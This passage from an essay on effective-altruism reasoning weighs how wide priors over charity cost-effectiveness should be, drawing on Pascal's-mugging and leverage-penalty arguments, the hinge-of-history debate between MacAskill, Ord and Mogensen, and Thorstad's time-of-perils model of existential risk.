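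The handbook's estimate for deworming was even higher, at 333 years per $1,000. GiveWell reported errors in that estimate in 2011 and now, after a decade of scrutiny, thinks deworming most likely achieves little. It still rates deworming about as highly as nets, because the pills are very cheap and there is a small chance that they greatly raise children's later incomes.

Other errors make the measured spread too small. Researchers mostly test programmes that already look promising, and they can rarely test lobbying or basic research, which include some of philanthropy's greatest successes. Taking all these errors into account, 80,000 Hours guesses that the best 2.5% of measurable programmes in a field are actually 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, compared with 8 to 20 times in the data. Including programmes that nobody can measure might add another factor of 2 to 10, though this range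 rests on impressions rather than data.

### Vaccination and smallpox

In a comment on GiveWell's November 2011 post, Shulman used vaccination to argue that a normal prior is far too narrow. Vaccinating people in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Under the normal prior in Karnofsky's model, a charity 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile would be 128 standard deviations above the mean. The chance of that is below one in 10^3,500, so fraud or error would always explain the evidence better than a charity that good.

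Karnofsky agreed in reply that a normal prior over lives saved was unreasonable. A log-normal prior can accommodate the example if it is wide enough. With a standard deviation of one power of ten, about one charity in 1,900 is at least 100 times as good as the 90th percentile. With Dickens's standard deviation of 0.5, the figure is about one in 15 million. A standard deviation of 0.5 looks too narrow for a class that includes charities in both rich and poor countries.

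The newer data support the same conclusion. The median health programme in the 2006 handbook is 38 times as cost-effective as the median UK one. Pooling equal numbers of the two kinds raises the standard deviation to about 1.15, compared with 0.8 and 0.9 separately. A broad reference class therefore doesn't always help the sceptic. Good charities are rare in Karnofsky's preferred class of all giving opportunities, but using that class also makes the prior wider.

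Beckstead's reply, that only foreseeable returns count against a narrow prior, matters most for smallpox eradication. Ord estimated that eradication has cost about $25 for each life saved so far, which makes it about 200 times as cost-effective as the handbook's median programme. Even taken at face value, this estimate doesn't refute a log-normal prior. If the standard deviation is 0.8 orders of magnitude, about one programme in 500 should do at least that well.

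Eradication could also have failed, so its expected value beforehand was lower. But hindsight can't explain the whole result, because even if people could have foreseen only a 10% chance of success, the expected cost was $250 per life saved, compared with up to $5,000 for the nets in GiveWell's recent figures.

Beckstead's reply is a much weaker objection to the vaccination example, because Shulman relied on experiments and government statistics that donors can read before they give. A prior over foreseeable good therefore has to allow for differences of at least a hundredfold between rich- and poor-country charities. It doesn't have to allow for billionfold differences, which nothing in the vaccination data suggests.

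### Whether donors have already taken the cheap gains

Karnofsky told his critics that there are "mechanisms for philanthropic efficiency", imperfect but good enough to make him sceptical of very large claims. His reasoning resembles the economists' joke that there can't be a $20 bill on the pavement, because somebody would have picked it up.

Vaccination supports him to some extent. The Gates Foundation and international agencies now pay for almost all of the childhood vaccinations that looked cheap in the 2006 handbook. 80,000 Hours points out that this can happen even if most donors aren't careful. If donors allocate 1% of the money in a field according to the evidence, that money can fund the most promising 1% of programmes, leaving only less effective ones for everyone else. Past successes may therefore make the options open to a donor today seem to differ more in cost-effectiveness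 than they do.

However, the mechanism is weaker than in a financial market, because an investor who spots an underpriced share makes money and can then buy more, while a donor who finds an excellent charity gets no larger budget. Future people also can't reward anyone for helping them. So the argument works best when the benefits are visible and well measured, as with vaccines.

Kaas applied the argument to risks from AI. If reducing them were far more cost-effective than tracking asteroids, there would have to be a reason nobody had taken the opportunity. He suggested several possible reasons. The subject spans many academic fields, experts disagreed about whether there was a problem at all, and the idea sounded absurd. Work on small asteroids also helps against large ones, but he saw no such overlap between everyday dangers and human-level AI. He admitted that each of these facts is also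 some evidence that the problem doesn't exist.

He was writing in 2013. Governments and companies now spend heavily on AI, and its risks are a mainstream political issue, so absurdity is a much weaker explanation for why any opportunity remains. This spending and attention may also have reduced the gains that are left.

Even someone who finds the argument convincing shouldn't let it narrow the prior very much. If a donor is 90% sure that philanthropy is efficient enough to have removed every extraordinary opportunity, such opportunities are still a tenth as likely as they would be if philanthropy were inefficient. To cut their probability by a factor of 10,000, the donor would have to be 99.99% sure that philanthropy is that efficient.

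### The record of grand claims

Karnofsky's other evidence was that rough calculations could have predicted enormous value for many past actions, few of which "panned out". He said he was speaking generally and intuitively, and he gave no count.

When Kaas tried to think of cases, he came up with religious claims about the afterlife or the end times, schemes for permanent social change, and attempts to intervene at key moments in nuclear arms races. These are hard to score. Although a prophecy with a date can be seen to fail, nobody can check a claim about the afterlife. An intervention that prevented a nuclear war might also look exactly like one that had no effect.

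Even with a clean record, a few failures would be only moderate evidence against a 10% chance of visible success for each grand project, as Kaas argued. At that rate, the chance that n independent projects all fail is 0.9^n. Compared with the hypothesis that such projects never succeed, seven failures roughly halve the odds on the 10% claim, 22 cut them to a tenth of their starting value, and 44 to a hundredth. For the "1% chance of saving the world" that Karnofsky mentioned, cutting the odds to a hundredth would take 458 failures.

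A few dozen failures could thus give someone good reason to reject a 10% success rate, and there may well have been that many. But the nets look better only if the donor at the start of the report puts the chance that the research group's calculation is right below one in 10,000. If the donor begins by treating every success rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, then after n failures in a row the chance that the next project succeeds is 1/(n + 2), so it would take about 10,000 failures to get that low. A donor who starts out more sceptical needs fewer failures, but then most of the answer comes from the initial scepticism rather than the record.

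The projects are also unlikely to be independent. If most past calculations failed because enthusiasts left out the obstacles, the record is strong evidence against a new calculation that also leaves them out, but much weaker evidence against one that includes them. So the reference class matters here too, and failed prophecies are weak evidence about asteroid tracking.

The evidence is better on how far careful people have to cut rough estimates. After investigating the cost-effectiveness of vaccine research, Hurford and Davis became far more wary of taking such estimates literally. They concluded that dividing an estimate by ten and calling the result conservative is not enough. The bednet estimate fell by a factor of 15, which supports their conclusion.

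The implications for much larger claims depend on how errors grow. The estimate for the nets fell from 18 times the handbook's median to 1.2 times. If every estimate shrinks by the same factor of 15, a charity that looks 10,000 times as good as the median is about 670 times as good. But the nets' estimate also kept only about 6% of its logarithm. If every estimate keeps that share, as in a log-normal model with a fixed error, the same charity is less than twice as good as the median. We can't tell from one programme which rule is right, but we could from estimates that researchers have rechecked in many fields.

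### What ordinary experience can show

Karnofsky also drew on the everyday experience of acting and seeing what happens. Kaas doubted that this experience extends to actions meant to affect the whole world, because people mostly notice effects that are small and close enough to trace. He compared it to seeing a million white swans in the northern hemisphere, which would justify expecting the first swan in the southern hemisphere to be white, but not at odds of a million to one.

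Experience is more useful for some parts of a long-run claim than for others. The research group's case might be that its work will produce a good proposal, that a government will adopt it, that the policy will reduce the risk of extinction, and that humanity will then flourish for millions of years. People have seen many research projects and attempts to influence governments, so they can justify fairly narrow priors for the first two steps. They have seen few policies aimed at reducing the risk of extinction and no future lasting millions of years.

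Since every step has to succeed, evidence that the early steps rarely do can still count heavily against the whole claim. If only one such group in 1,000 ever changes a policy, a group's chance of preventing extinction by changing policy can't exceed one in 1,000. But experience provides no comparable limit on the size of the benefit.

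## What our place in history implies

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a limit on impact that doesn't depend on experience with charities. If N people will ever live, only a few of them can decide what happens to all N. So someone who doesn't yet know which of those people they are should put their chance of being one of the few at about 1/N.

### Hanson's penalty

Yudkowsky worked through the idea in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) and called it a leverage penalty. Suppose people count as responsible for an outcome only if at most ten people's decisions led to it, and at most ten such outcomes settle any one person's fate. A person picked at random then has at most a 100/N chance of being responsible for the fates of N people. The expected number of lives, which is that chance multiplied by N, is therefore at most 100, however large N is.

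If the chance is exactly 1/N, the prior expected impact is one life, whether N is ten billion or 10^50. The total expected impact over all values of N is infinite, as it is for a power law with an alpha of 1. To keep the total finite, Yudkowsky added a complexity penalty like Solomonoff's, so that the probabilities of all possible worlds add up to 1.

Now suppose someone finds evidence that is L times as likely if they can affect N people as if they can't. The odds rise from about 1/N to L/N, and

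expected impact = NL/(N + L)

This expected value is close to the smaller of N, the number of lives at stake, and L, the likelihood ratio of the evidence. In Pascal's mugging, evidence that favours the stranger's story by a billion to one makes his offer worth about a billion lives, and he gains nothing by raising his promise from 10^50 lives to 3^^^3. Yudkowsky was uneasy about this result, because the victim would pay while remaining practically certain that it did no good. He thought he should question his own prior, and not merely update it, if a stranger really tore open the sky to prove his powers.

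For smaller numbers, evidence can overcome the penalty completely. One bit of evidence doubles the odds on a claim, and 10^50 is about 2^166, so a claim to affect 10^50 lives needs about 166 bits to reach even odds. Yudkowsky at first called this "just" 166 bits, but he agreed when a reader replied that 166 independent bits is a lot for a novel argument to provide.

Watching 166 coin tosses provides evidence of about 10^50 to 1 for the exact sequence that came up. An argument for a charity can't provide that much, because people accept bad arguments far more often than once in 10^50 attempts. But Yudkowsky replied that anyone this strict about the evidence should be equally suspicious of the 10^-50 prior, since they may have calculated it wrongly.

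The penalty applies to one person's influence, but with large enough numbers it also restricts what people can believe about the size of the future. Yudkowsky imagined a physicist whose simple equations explain dark energy perfectly and imply that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants, or 10 to the power of 10^100. Everyone alive would then have some influence over a googolplex of lives. Under the penalty, her colleague would need about 3 × 10^100 bits of evidence to accept that, but his eyes send his brain only about a million bits a second. So he has to reject the equations because they would make people too important, which is the same odd step as in Shulman's charity doomsday argument.

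### The evidence that we live early

Yudkowsky thought ordinary experience could supply enough evidence for any future that fits inside the observable universe. Suppose the future could hold 10^80 centuries of life, and the 100 billion people who have lived so far decide how it goes. Allowing for ten similarly important decisions, he put the prior chance of being one of those people at about 10^-68, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. But if only 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries feel like life on Earth today, someone can tell that they are living in one of them by looking around the room.

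Nearly all of the improbability comes from being early. If 10,000 people make a major contribution to a project that saves the future, being one of them is only ten million times less likely than being an early human, which adds about 23 bits of improbability.

This makes the penalty count much less against the research group, because a donor who buys nets also lives early. If the eight billion people alive today jointly determine whether humanity survives, their average share is one in eight billion. The research group's one-in-a-billion chance is only eight times that. If everyone together could change the chance of survival by only one percentage point, the group's chance would be 800 times the average share, which is a bolder claim but not an astronomical one.

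Yudkowsky's reply doesn't show that humanity will have a distant future, though. We can tell by looking around the room that we don't live in one, but the room would look the same if humanity were about to die out. It would also look the same in a good enough simulation. Yudkowsky took the vast future as given and set these questions aside as separate.

Suppose we initially consider three worlds equally likely. In the first, humanity dies out early whatever anyone does, and each person affects only their own century of life. In the second, 10^11 early people decide the fate of 10^80 centuries of life. The third is like the second, except that later people run 10^20 simulations of each early life. Someone with our experiences in the third world is almost certainly in a simulation, and their average influence is 10^20 times smaller than in the second world.

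How we should update depends on how we should reason from our own existence. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, we reason as if we were picked at random from the people within each possible world, which favours worlds where a large share of people have experiences like ours. Under the *self-indication assumption*, we also weight each world in proportion to its population. Together, the two assumptions favour worlds where a large number of people have experiences like ours. In the table, a world's contribution is its posterior probability times a person's average influence there, measured in centuries of life.

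| World | Average influence | Posterior, self-sampling only | Contribution | Posterior, both assumptions | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early extinction | 1 | nearly 1 | 1 | 10^-20 | 10^-20 |
| Vast future, no simulations | 10^69 | 10^-69 | 1 | 10^-20 | 10^49 |
| Vast future, simulations | 10^49 | 10^-49 | 1 | nearly 1 | 10^49 |

With self-sampling only, every world contributes one century of life, as in Hanson's result. Once we learn that we live early, we doubt that the future is large instead of doubting our influence over it. Philosophers call this the doomsday argument. If we add self-indication, early extinction and a vast future without simulations are again equally likely. Then we almost certainly live in a simulation, but our expected impact is still about 2 × 10^49 centuries of life.

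Yudkowsky once thought that Hanson's penalty would lead people to conclude that they were living in a simulation, rather than that work on existential risk was ineffective. In *Pascal's Muggle* he no longer thought the penalty forced that conclusion for futures of up to 10^80 lives. Someone who assigns simulations zero prior probability can drop the third row. Being in a simulation would reduce our influence over the future, but not the future's value.

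In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Kaas objected that nobody can be sure which account of this kind of reasoning is right. If we treat that doubt as an ordinary probability, he argued, Pascal's mugging comes back. The table supports him. Even a one-in-a-million chance that self-indication is correct leaves an expected impact of about 2 × 10^43 centuries of life. (Self-indication has a serious drawback of its own, which is that it makes us nearly certain, without any astronomy, that the universe is full of people.)

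Kaas listed other ways in which our apparent influence over a vast future might be an illusion. Settling other stars may be impossible, or some future technology may make extinction almost inevitable. Either would shrink the future itself. Or we may be insane in some way we can't identify, though that would undermine the sceptic's reasoning too. He asked sceptics to say which of these they had in mind and how large a discount it justified. That seems fair, because someone who is 99% sure that the future is an illusion should divide its expected value by 100, not by 10^50.

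### MacAskill's prior over times

In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, MacAskill (2020) accepts that we live unusually early and asks whether people today can do more good than people who come later. He measures how influential a time is by how much good a donor can expect to do by spending a given amount then, rather than investing it. At 5% a year after inflation, money invested for 200 years grows 17,000-fold, so a donor needs unusually good opportunities to justify spending now.

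He tests the claim that we are among the most influential of an astronomical number of people who will ever live. Using self-sampling, he puts the prior chance of being among the m most influential of n people at m/n. If humanity settles 0.1% of the galaxy's stars and 10^24 people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in 10^18. With only 10^14 people to come, it is one in 100 million.

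To raise a probability from one in 100 million to 10%, we would need evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a ratio of about 3. The case for our importance consists of informal arguments about AI or about a period of unusually high risk, and MacAskill doubts that these are much better evidence than a well-run trial.

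He also finds the claim "fishy", because he thinks people who conclude that everything depends on them have probably made a mistake. Similarly, if we dealt out a shuffled pack and every suit came out in perfect sequence, we would have a reason to doubt the shuffle that a random-looking order wouldn't give us.

In his 2019 blog post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, which he later developed into the chapter, MacAskill guessed that at least one century in 100 would have looked like history's turning point to people living in it. His candidates include the early days of Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars. If he is right, the fact that our own time looks like the turning point can raise the odds that it is by a factor of at most 100.

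This is a good reason to distrust the impression that our time is special. It has less force against differences we can measure, and MacAskill grants two important ones, that everyone still lives on one planet and that the economy is growing very fast. Growth has to slow down, because even at 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He reasons that anyone who sees a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that our time is among the most influential 10,000 years.

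If we spread that 10% evenly over 100 centuries, ours gets 0.1%. In the 2019 post, MacAskill started from a prior of one in a million for this century and ended up between 0.1% and 1%, though he called the range very made-up.

Even a 0.1% chance that this is the most influential century is enough to favour the research group. Suppose the group's calculation is right if this is that century, and the gift saves no one otherwise. The gift then saves an expected 10,000 lives, ten times as many as the nets. MacAskill himself wrote in 2019 that a chance this small may be enough to make long-run effects the most important ones. His argument is about how our influence compares with other people's, and he assumes that the future has enormous value.

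### Ord's alternative

Ord replied to the 2019 post that MacAskill's conclusion depended mostly on his prior, and that he had chosen the wrong one. Once humanity goes extinct or one set of values gains permanent control, no later century can be the decisive one. Ord therefore wanted a prior that gives more weight to earlier centuries.

One such prior comes from Laplace's rule of succession, the same rule that gives a project a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures in a row. Here n is the number of centuries without a decisive event, and every possible chance per century is again assumed equally likely at the start. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives a chance of about one in 2,000 that a decisive event happens in the next century.

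Ord preferred to count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about one in 20. He also preferred the Jeffreys prior, a variant that gives more weight to chances near 0 and 1 and roughly halves the results. Another commenter suggested averaging many simple patterns of influence over time.

| Method | Question | Prior |
|---|---|---|
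| Equal chances for 10^24 people | Are we among the million most influential? | 1 in 10^18 |
| Equal chances for a million centuries | Is this the most influential century? | 1 in 1 million |
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | Will a decisive event happen this century? | 1 in 2,000 |
| Jeffreys prior, counting lives | Will a decisive event happen this century? | 1 in 40 |
| Average of simple patterns | Will the most influential moment come in the next ten centuries? | 1 in 100 |

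MacAskill objected that Laplace's rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. The first person ever to live would have to give themselves a 50% chance of being the strongest person of all time. If exactly three people will ever live, their chances of being the most influential add up to only three-quarters, although one of them has to be. The answer also depends on when we start counting. The chance that this century is the most influential is more than one in five if we start at the Industrial Revolution, but about one in two million if we start with the first mammals.

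Ord answered that he would use the rule where an early event prevents later ones, but not for things like strength when the total population is known. That deals with the first two objections, since the missing quarter is the chance that no decisive event happens during the three lives. The starting date is a harder problem. Ord suggested first judging how long it would take for such an event to have an even chance of happening, but then the prior depends on that judgement as well as on the rule.

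MacAskill pointed out that he and Ord were assigning priors to different claims. MacAskill's prior is about influence alone, while Ord's is about whether a decisive event will happen soon. The chance of such an event affects the expected value of the future, because the event may be extinction, but it affects a donor's influence only if people can foresee the event and do something about it.

Still, Ord doesn't need to show that his prior is right. If a donor gives that prior a 10% chance of being right and uses its figure of one in 40, the overall chance is at least one in 400, however small the figure from MacAskill's prior is.

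Two commenters discussed whether history could settle how wide the prior should be. One argued that a prior like MacAskill's would have made it extremely unlikely that humanity would reach the Moon within its first million years. The other replied that a prior like Ord's would have made it unlikely that humanity would take as long as it did, and added that first occurrences may cluster early even if extremes don't. For example, the first year in which somebody is called Steve may come long before the year with the most Steves.

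In the later chapter, MacAskill called Ord's proposal a red herring. He agreed that people at earlier times are more likely to be influential, but wanted to treat the reasons for this as evidence rather than build them into the prior. Both methods give the same answer if applied correctly. But under MacAskill's method, one in 10^18 is a poor guide to what anyone should believe, because it leaves out facts about our time that he thinks should change the answer a great deal.

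### Futures in which humanity dies out

MacAskill's claim about our influence assumes that humanity survives and becomes enormous. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that this misrepresents people who think our time is important because we might go extinct. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, we would know that humanity was going to survive, and preventing extinction would not be urgent.

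Mogensen suggests assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is enormous. The prior is then the average of 1/N over all possible futures, where N is the number of people from now on. This can be far larger than 1 divided by the average N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, one in 7,700 of them is among the million most influential people from now on. The overall prior is therefore at least one in 77,000, about 10^13 times MacAskill's one in 10^18.

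This calculation is correct, but the extra probability comes from futures in which humanity dies out. Those futures give a donor a reason to act only if somebody could have prevented the extinction. If nobody could, the last generation ranks as the most influential only because nobody comes after it. Mogensen's reply therefore removes the astronomically small prior without showing that anyone has much influence.

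MacAskill also makes an argument from past trends that doesn't rely on the prior. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and had no idea how long humanity might last. We would rather that person had left us money than tried to improve the distant future directly. Since knowledge is still growing, MacAskill expects people after us to be able to do more good than we can.

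Mogensen replies that the value of investing may have risen along with the value of spending. If the two have always been equal, the trend gives no reason to wait. He also finds the distinction between investing and spending unclear, because MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count other lasting changes to people's values as direct spending.

Even if the argument from past trends succeeds, it shows only that later people will have more influence than we do, and our influence could still be very large. A donor who invests money for later people to use is also relying on humanity to survive until then.

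## Whether a wide prior favours reducing existential risk

A wide prior reduces a large estimate less than a narrow one would, but that alone doesn't justify giving the donor's $1 million to the research group. Survival also has to lead to a long and good future, and funding the group has to benefit that future more than buying nets would.

### An all-or-nothing bet

In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Kaas avoids choosing a shape for the prior by assuming that a charity's true value is either the estimate, E, or zero. It is E with probability p, and zero if the reasoning behind the estimate has failed completely. The charity's expected value is then pE, and the donor only has to ask how small p must be before another option is better.

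Kaas's main example is the asteroid survey, which cost about $100 million and, on his figures, removed a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century. Impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happen about once every hundred million years, and he assumed each would kill everyone. With a population of about ten billion, a one-in-a-million risk amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. So each $10,000 saved, in expectation, one present life and one ten-billionth of humanity's future.

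At $1,000 per life, international aid saves ten people for the same money. The survey was therefore the better buy if a ten-billionth of the future is worth more than nine lives, which means the whole future must be worth more than 90 billion. At ten billion births a century, that many people would be born in nine centuries. With 10^16 future lives, the survey would match aid even if p were one in 100,000.

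Finding an asteroid saves lives only if someone can deflect it. Kaas included the cost of deflection in his estimate. Even if deflection cost $100 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of needing it would add only $100 million to the expected cost. He still assumed that the deflection would work.

For AI, Kaas used a talk in which Anna Salamon estimated that research on its risks saves eight present lives per dollar. That is 8,000 times as many as aid saves, without counting future people, so a donor who cared only about people alive today would need a p of roughly one in 10,000 to prefer aid. Kaas thought that cutting the estimate by a few powers of ten might not change the point, though dividing it by 10,000 would eliminate the advantage in present lives. If Salamon's figure is close to right, the case for this research doesn't depend on a prior over the far future.

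The bet leaves out estimates that are far too high but not worthless, and including them would favour the charity. It also leaves out charities that do harm. Finally, it takes E as given, and when E includes the future, E contains an assumption about what happens after humanity survives.

### How many centuries survival adds

Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century, and every century has the same value, v. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad works through this model, which he takes from Ord. A gift that removes a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv, whatever r is. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect 1/r centuries in all, counting this one, so surviving is worth v/r. The gift raises the chance of surviving by fr, and multiplying fr by v/r gives fv.

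If the risk of existential catastrophe is r in every century, removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life. If r is 20%, close to Ord's estimate of one in six for existential catastrophe by 2100, surviving this century is worth five centuries of human life. With ten billion lives per century, the research group's one-in-a-billion reduction is worth 50 lives, while the nets save 1,000. Surviving would be worth the 10^16 lives in the original calculation only if the risk were one in a million per century.

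A wide prior over r does not raise the expected value of the gift if the group removes the same share of the risk at every r. The gift is then worth 50 lives whatever r is, and so 50 lives on average. The average could be much higher if the group cut the risk by one in a billion at every r, because 1/r is enormous when r is tiny. But that cut is much harder to make when r is small. For the same $1 million, the group would have to remove a thousandth of a one-in-a-million risk, compared with five billionths of a 20% risk.

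This changes if later centuries are worth more than this one. The table gives Thorstad's values for removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in multiples of the present century's value.

| Value of the nth century from now | Risk 20% | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Proportional to n | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Proportional to n² | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Proportional to n³ | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

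With growth, the width of the prior over r matters again. Someone who gives 99% probability to the 20% risk and 1% to a risk of 0.2% gets about 504 centuries in the third row instead of 4.5. The fourth row describes a civilisation that settles space in every direction at a fixed speed. Thorstad warns against assuming such growth, since demographers expect the world's population to shrink.

In every row with growth, removing a tenth of the risk is worth less when the risk is high. People who think humanity is in great danger tend to believe the opposite. Thorstad thinks their best defence is what he calls the *time of perils* hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's: risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If the danger lasts N centuries and the safe future after it is worth S, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

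fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1)S

The first term is never more than one century. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety, and it shrinks quickly as N grows. With a risk of 20% per century that later falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten and 0.1 if it lasts fifty.

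Under this hypothesis, if the risk falls to one in a million after two centuries, surviving the present century is worth about 800,000 centuries, and the gift to the research group is worth eight million lives. The gift remains better than the nets unless the danger lasts more than 42 centuries.

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk weak. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but neither explained how wisdom would cut the risk by several powers of ten. A united world would have more reason to prevent extinction than separate countries do, since each country bears only part of the loss. But two countries each already contain over 15% of humanity, so unification would raise the stakes for either government less than sevenfold. Settling other planets protects against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000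 per century.

Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this spending can eventually drive existential risk towards zero. But the model assumes that the danger comes from consumption, while the risks that worry people most come from new technology. It also assumes that societies spend the optimal amount on safety, although each country would rather let others pay.

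Thorstad also sets aside the argument that advanced AI might put civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk, because he considers it too large for the paper. His critics rely on this possibility more than on any of the arguments he rejects.

One could also doubt that averting a catastrophe improves humanity's long-run prospects much, even if risk does fall later. Preventing extinction this year makes a slightly longer history more likely, but it may not make a history of a million centuries more likely by the same amount. Whether it does depends on the danger. If someone deflects an asteroid, the world's prospects should be about as good as if the asteroid had never existed. If a treaty keeps a weapon out of use for ten years and then lapses, it may only delay most of the danger. The group's estimate is a fair guide only if its work resembles deflecting the asteroid.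 Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model Thorstad uses by varying how long a reduction in risk lasts and how risk changes over time.

### Whether a 1% chance is enough

Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied in *Rule high stakes in, not out* (2025) that an improbable hypothesis can still account for nearly all of an expected value. A 1% chance that survival is worth 800,000 centuries contributes 8,000 centuries, far more than the five expected under a constant 20% risk per century. To show that the expected stakes are low, Thorstad would have to show that the hypothesis is vanishingly improbable.

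The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a similar case in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He supposed a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, perhaps thanks to advanced AI, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it before something else caused its extinction. Together, these assumptions divide the value of preventing extinction by 100. An estimate of 10^52 future lives would fall to 10^50, and even one of 10^30 would fall only to 10^28, which is still very large.

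A commenter on that post noticed that the argument had changed. It began with dangerous technology and a large future, but it now depends on a technology that can remove every other danger if people handle it well. Anyone who doubts that such a technology is possible has little reason to accept the conclusion.

In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) objects to how both critics chose their probabilities. The gambit is to respond to a lack of evidence for a claim by giving it a modest probability and multiplying by enormous stakes. Anyone can do this with an invented scenario, such as his "time of carols", in which everybody in the future has to listen to Christmas carols forever. Thorstad says he would give that scenario a probability below 10^-100. To decide which scenarios deserve a higher probability, we have to argue about how plausible they are.

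He also breaks the time of perils into three claims. Risk must be very high now, perhaps 10–20% this century. It must fall by four or five powers of ten within a few centuries, and then stay low for a million years or more. He doubts that all three together deserve a probability anywhere near 1%, and thinks even 10^-15 isn't obviously too low.

Chappell replied in the comments that he had been explaining how expected values work, using 1% as an illustration. He had already excluded cases in which equal and opposite stakes cancel out, and he found the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols. He also complained that Thorstad had argued in his original paper only that the case for the time of perils hypothesis was inconclusive. Another commenter thought the real disagreement was about whether the hypothesis has a probability below something like one in 10,000. That is close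 to the donor's threshold of one in 8,000, since a one-in-8,000 chance of saving eight million lives is worth 1,000 lives.

Chappell is right about the logic, and Thorstad is right that somebody has to defend the 1%. But breaking the hypothesis into parts makes it look less probable than it is, because the parts aren't independent. A civilisation that had cut its risk ten-thousandfold would probably have done so by some means that lasts. Risk could also fall in many different ways, and only one of them has to happen for the hypothesis to be true, whereas the time of carols is a single peculiar story. These points make 10^-15 hard to defend, but they don't justify 1%.

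One commenter on Chappell's post argued that a 10% credence in the time of perils is itself overconfident, because it implies near-certainty of surviving each later century. The commenter withdrew the objection after realising that the risk in the nth century needs to fall only in proportion to 1/n for the expected future to be infinite. That is correct, but the expected number of centuries survived can grow very slowly as the time horizon lengthens. Two risks that both eventually fall as 1/n can also give very different results. If the risk starts at one in five and continues as one in six, one in seven and so on, humanity can expect to live through about 49 of the next million centuries. If the risk is instead 20% divided by n, so that it is 10% in the second century and 2% in the tenth, humanity can expect to live through about 68,000.

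Thorstad's strongest point is that repeated discounts for uncertainty multiply. The gift is worth eight million lives if the danger ends after two centuries. A donor who gives a 10% chance to that hypothesis, 10% to the group's estimate of its own influence, 10% to its work having lasting effects and 10% to the moral view that counts all future lives equally is left with an expected value of 800 lives, fewer than the nets save. Starting from 10^52 future lives instead of 10^16 would multiply that value by 10^36, enough to offset 36 more tenfold discounts. The result therefore depends on the largest future a donor takes seriously, and Wilkinson has shown that the expected value may not exist if the prior's tail is heavy enough.

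Repeated doubts also matter to people who ignore very small probabilities. Émile Borel recommended ignoring anything below about one in a million, which already excludes the group's one in a billion. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, respond by considering what society can do as a whole. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Thorstad replies that this chance also shrinks once we discount it for doubts about the time of perils and about moral theory.

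### Other causes that change the future

A long future favours the research group only if the group changes it more than other gifts do. On relative merit, which includes ripple effects, the group was at most 1,000 times better than the nets if the nets raised humanity's chance of survival by one in a trillion. So if the group's estimate has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of being right, the nets are better however large the future is. With the much smaller ripple effect that Kaas calculated from economic growth, the threshold is about one in eight million.

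Kaas thought it would be a great coincidence if the best way to save lives in poor countries were also the best way to make humanity safer. Aid designed to speed up growth would be quite different from giving out bednets, and even growth seemed to him an unlikely way to make humanity safer. He quoted Bostrom's estimate that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years in settling space. His argument makes it unlikely that donating bednets is the best way to improve the far future, but it doesn't show how much worse it is than the best option.

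The nets are also not the only alternative to reducing existential risk. In a comment on Kaas's essay, Beckstead described strategies ranging from stopping a particular asteroid, to persuading powerful people to care about the far future, to education and economic growth. He was highly uncertain which end of the range is better. In a paper that Chappell discusses, Greaves and Christian Tarsney report that some people who prioritise the far future think their best options are at most 10 times better than ordinary good works, while others think they are at least 10,000 times better.

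Chappell's principle also supports work other than preventing extinction. He thinks we should give some credence to the economist Tyler Cowen's view that growth compounds over very long periods, and to the population models that Alexandrie and Eden examined. In those models, a disaster that destroys buildings and machines along with people leaves the population permanently smaller, while a plague that kills as many people but leaves the capital intact does far less lasting damage. If the models are right, saving a life and adding enough capital to support it could permanently increase the population. If a small credence in vast stakes is enough to justify work on extinction, it is also enough to justify promoting growth or saving lives in this way. A wide prior over the future is therefore a reason to look for donations with lasting effects, including those that don't reduce extinction risk.

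### When the future may be bad

A wide prior over the size of the future doesn't favour reducing existential risk if the future is as likely to be terrible as wonderful. *Axiological Cluelessness*, a 2025 preprint, argues that this may be our situation. Its main evidence is the poor record of long-range forecasts. Philip Tetlock, who studied experts' political and economic predictions for 20 years, found that their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years ahead. Some demographers refuse to forecast populations more than about 30 years ahead. Estimates of the value of survival, by contrast, assume that people's lives will be good on average for the next 100 million to 10 billion years.

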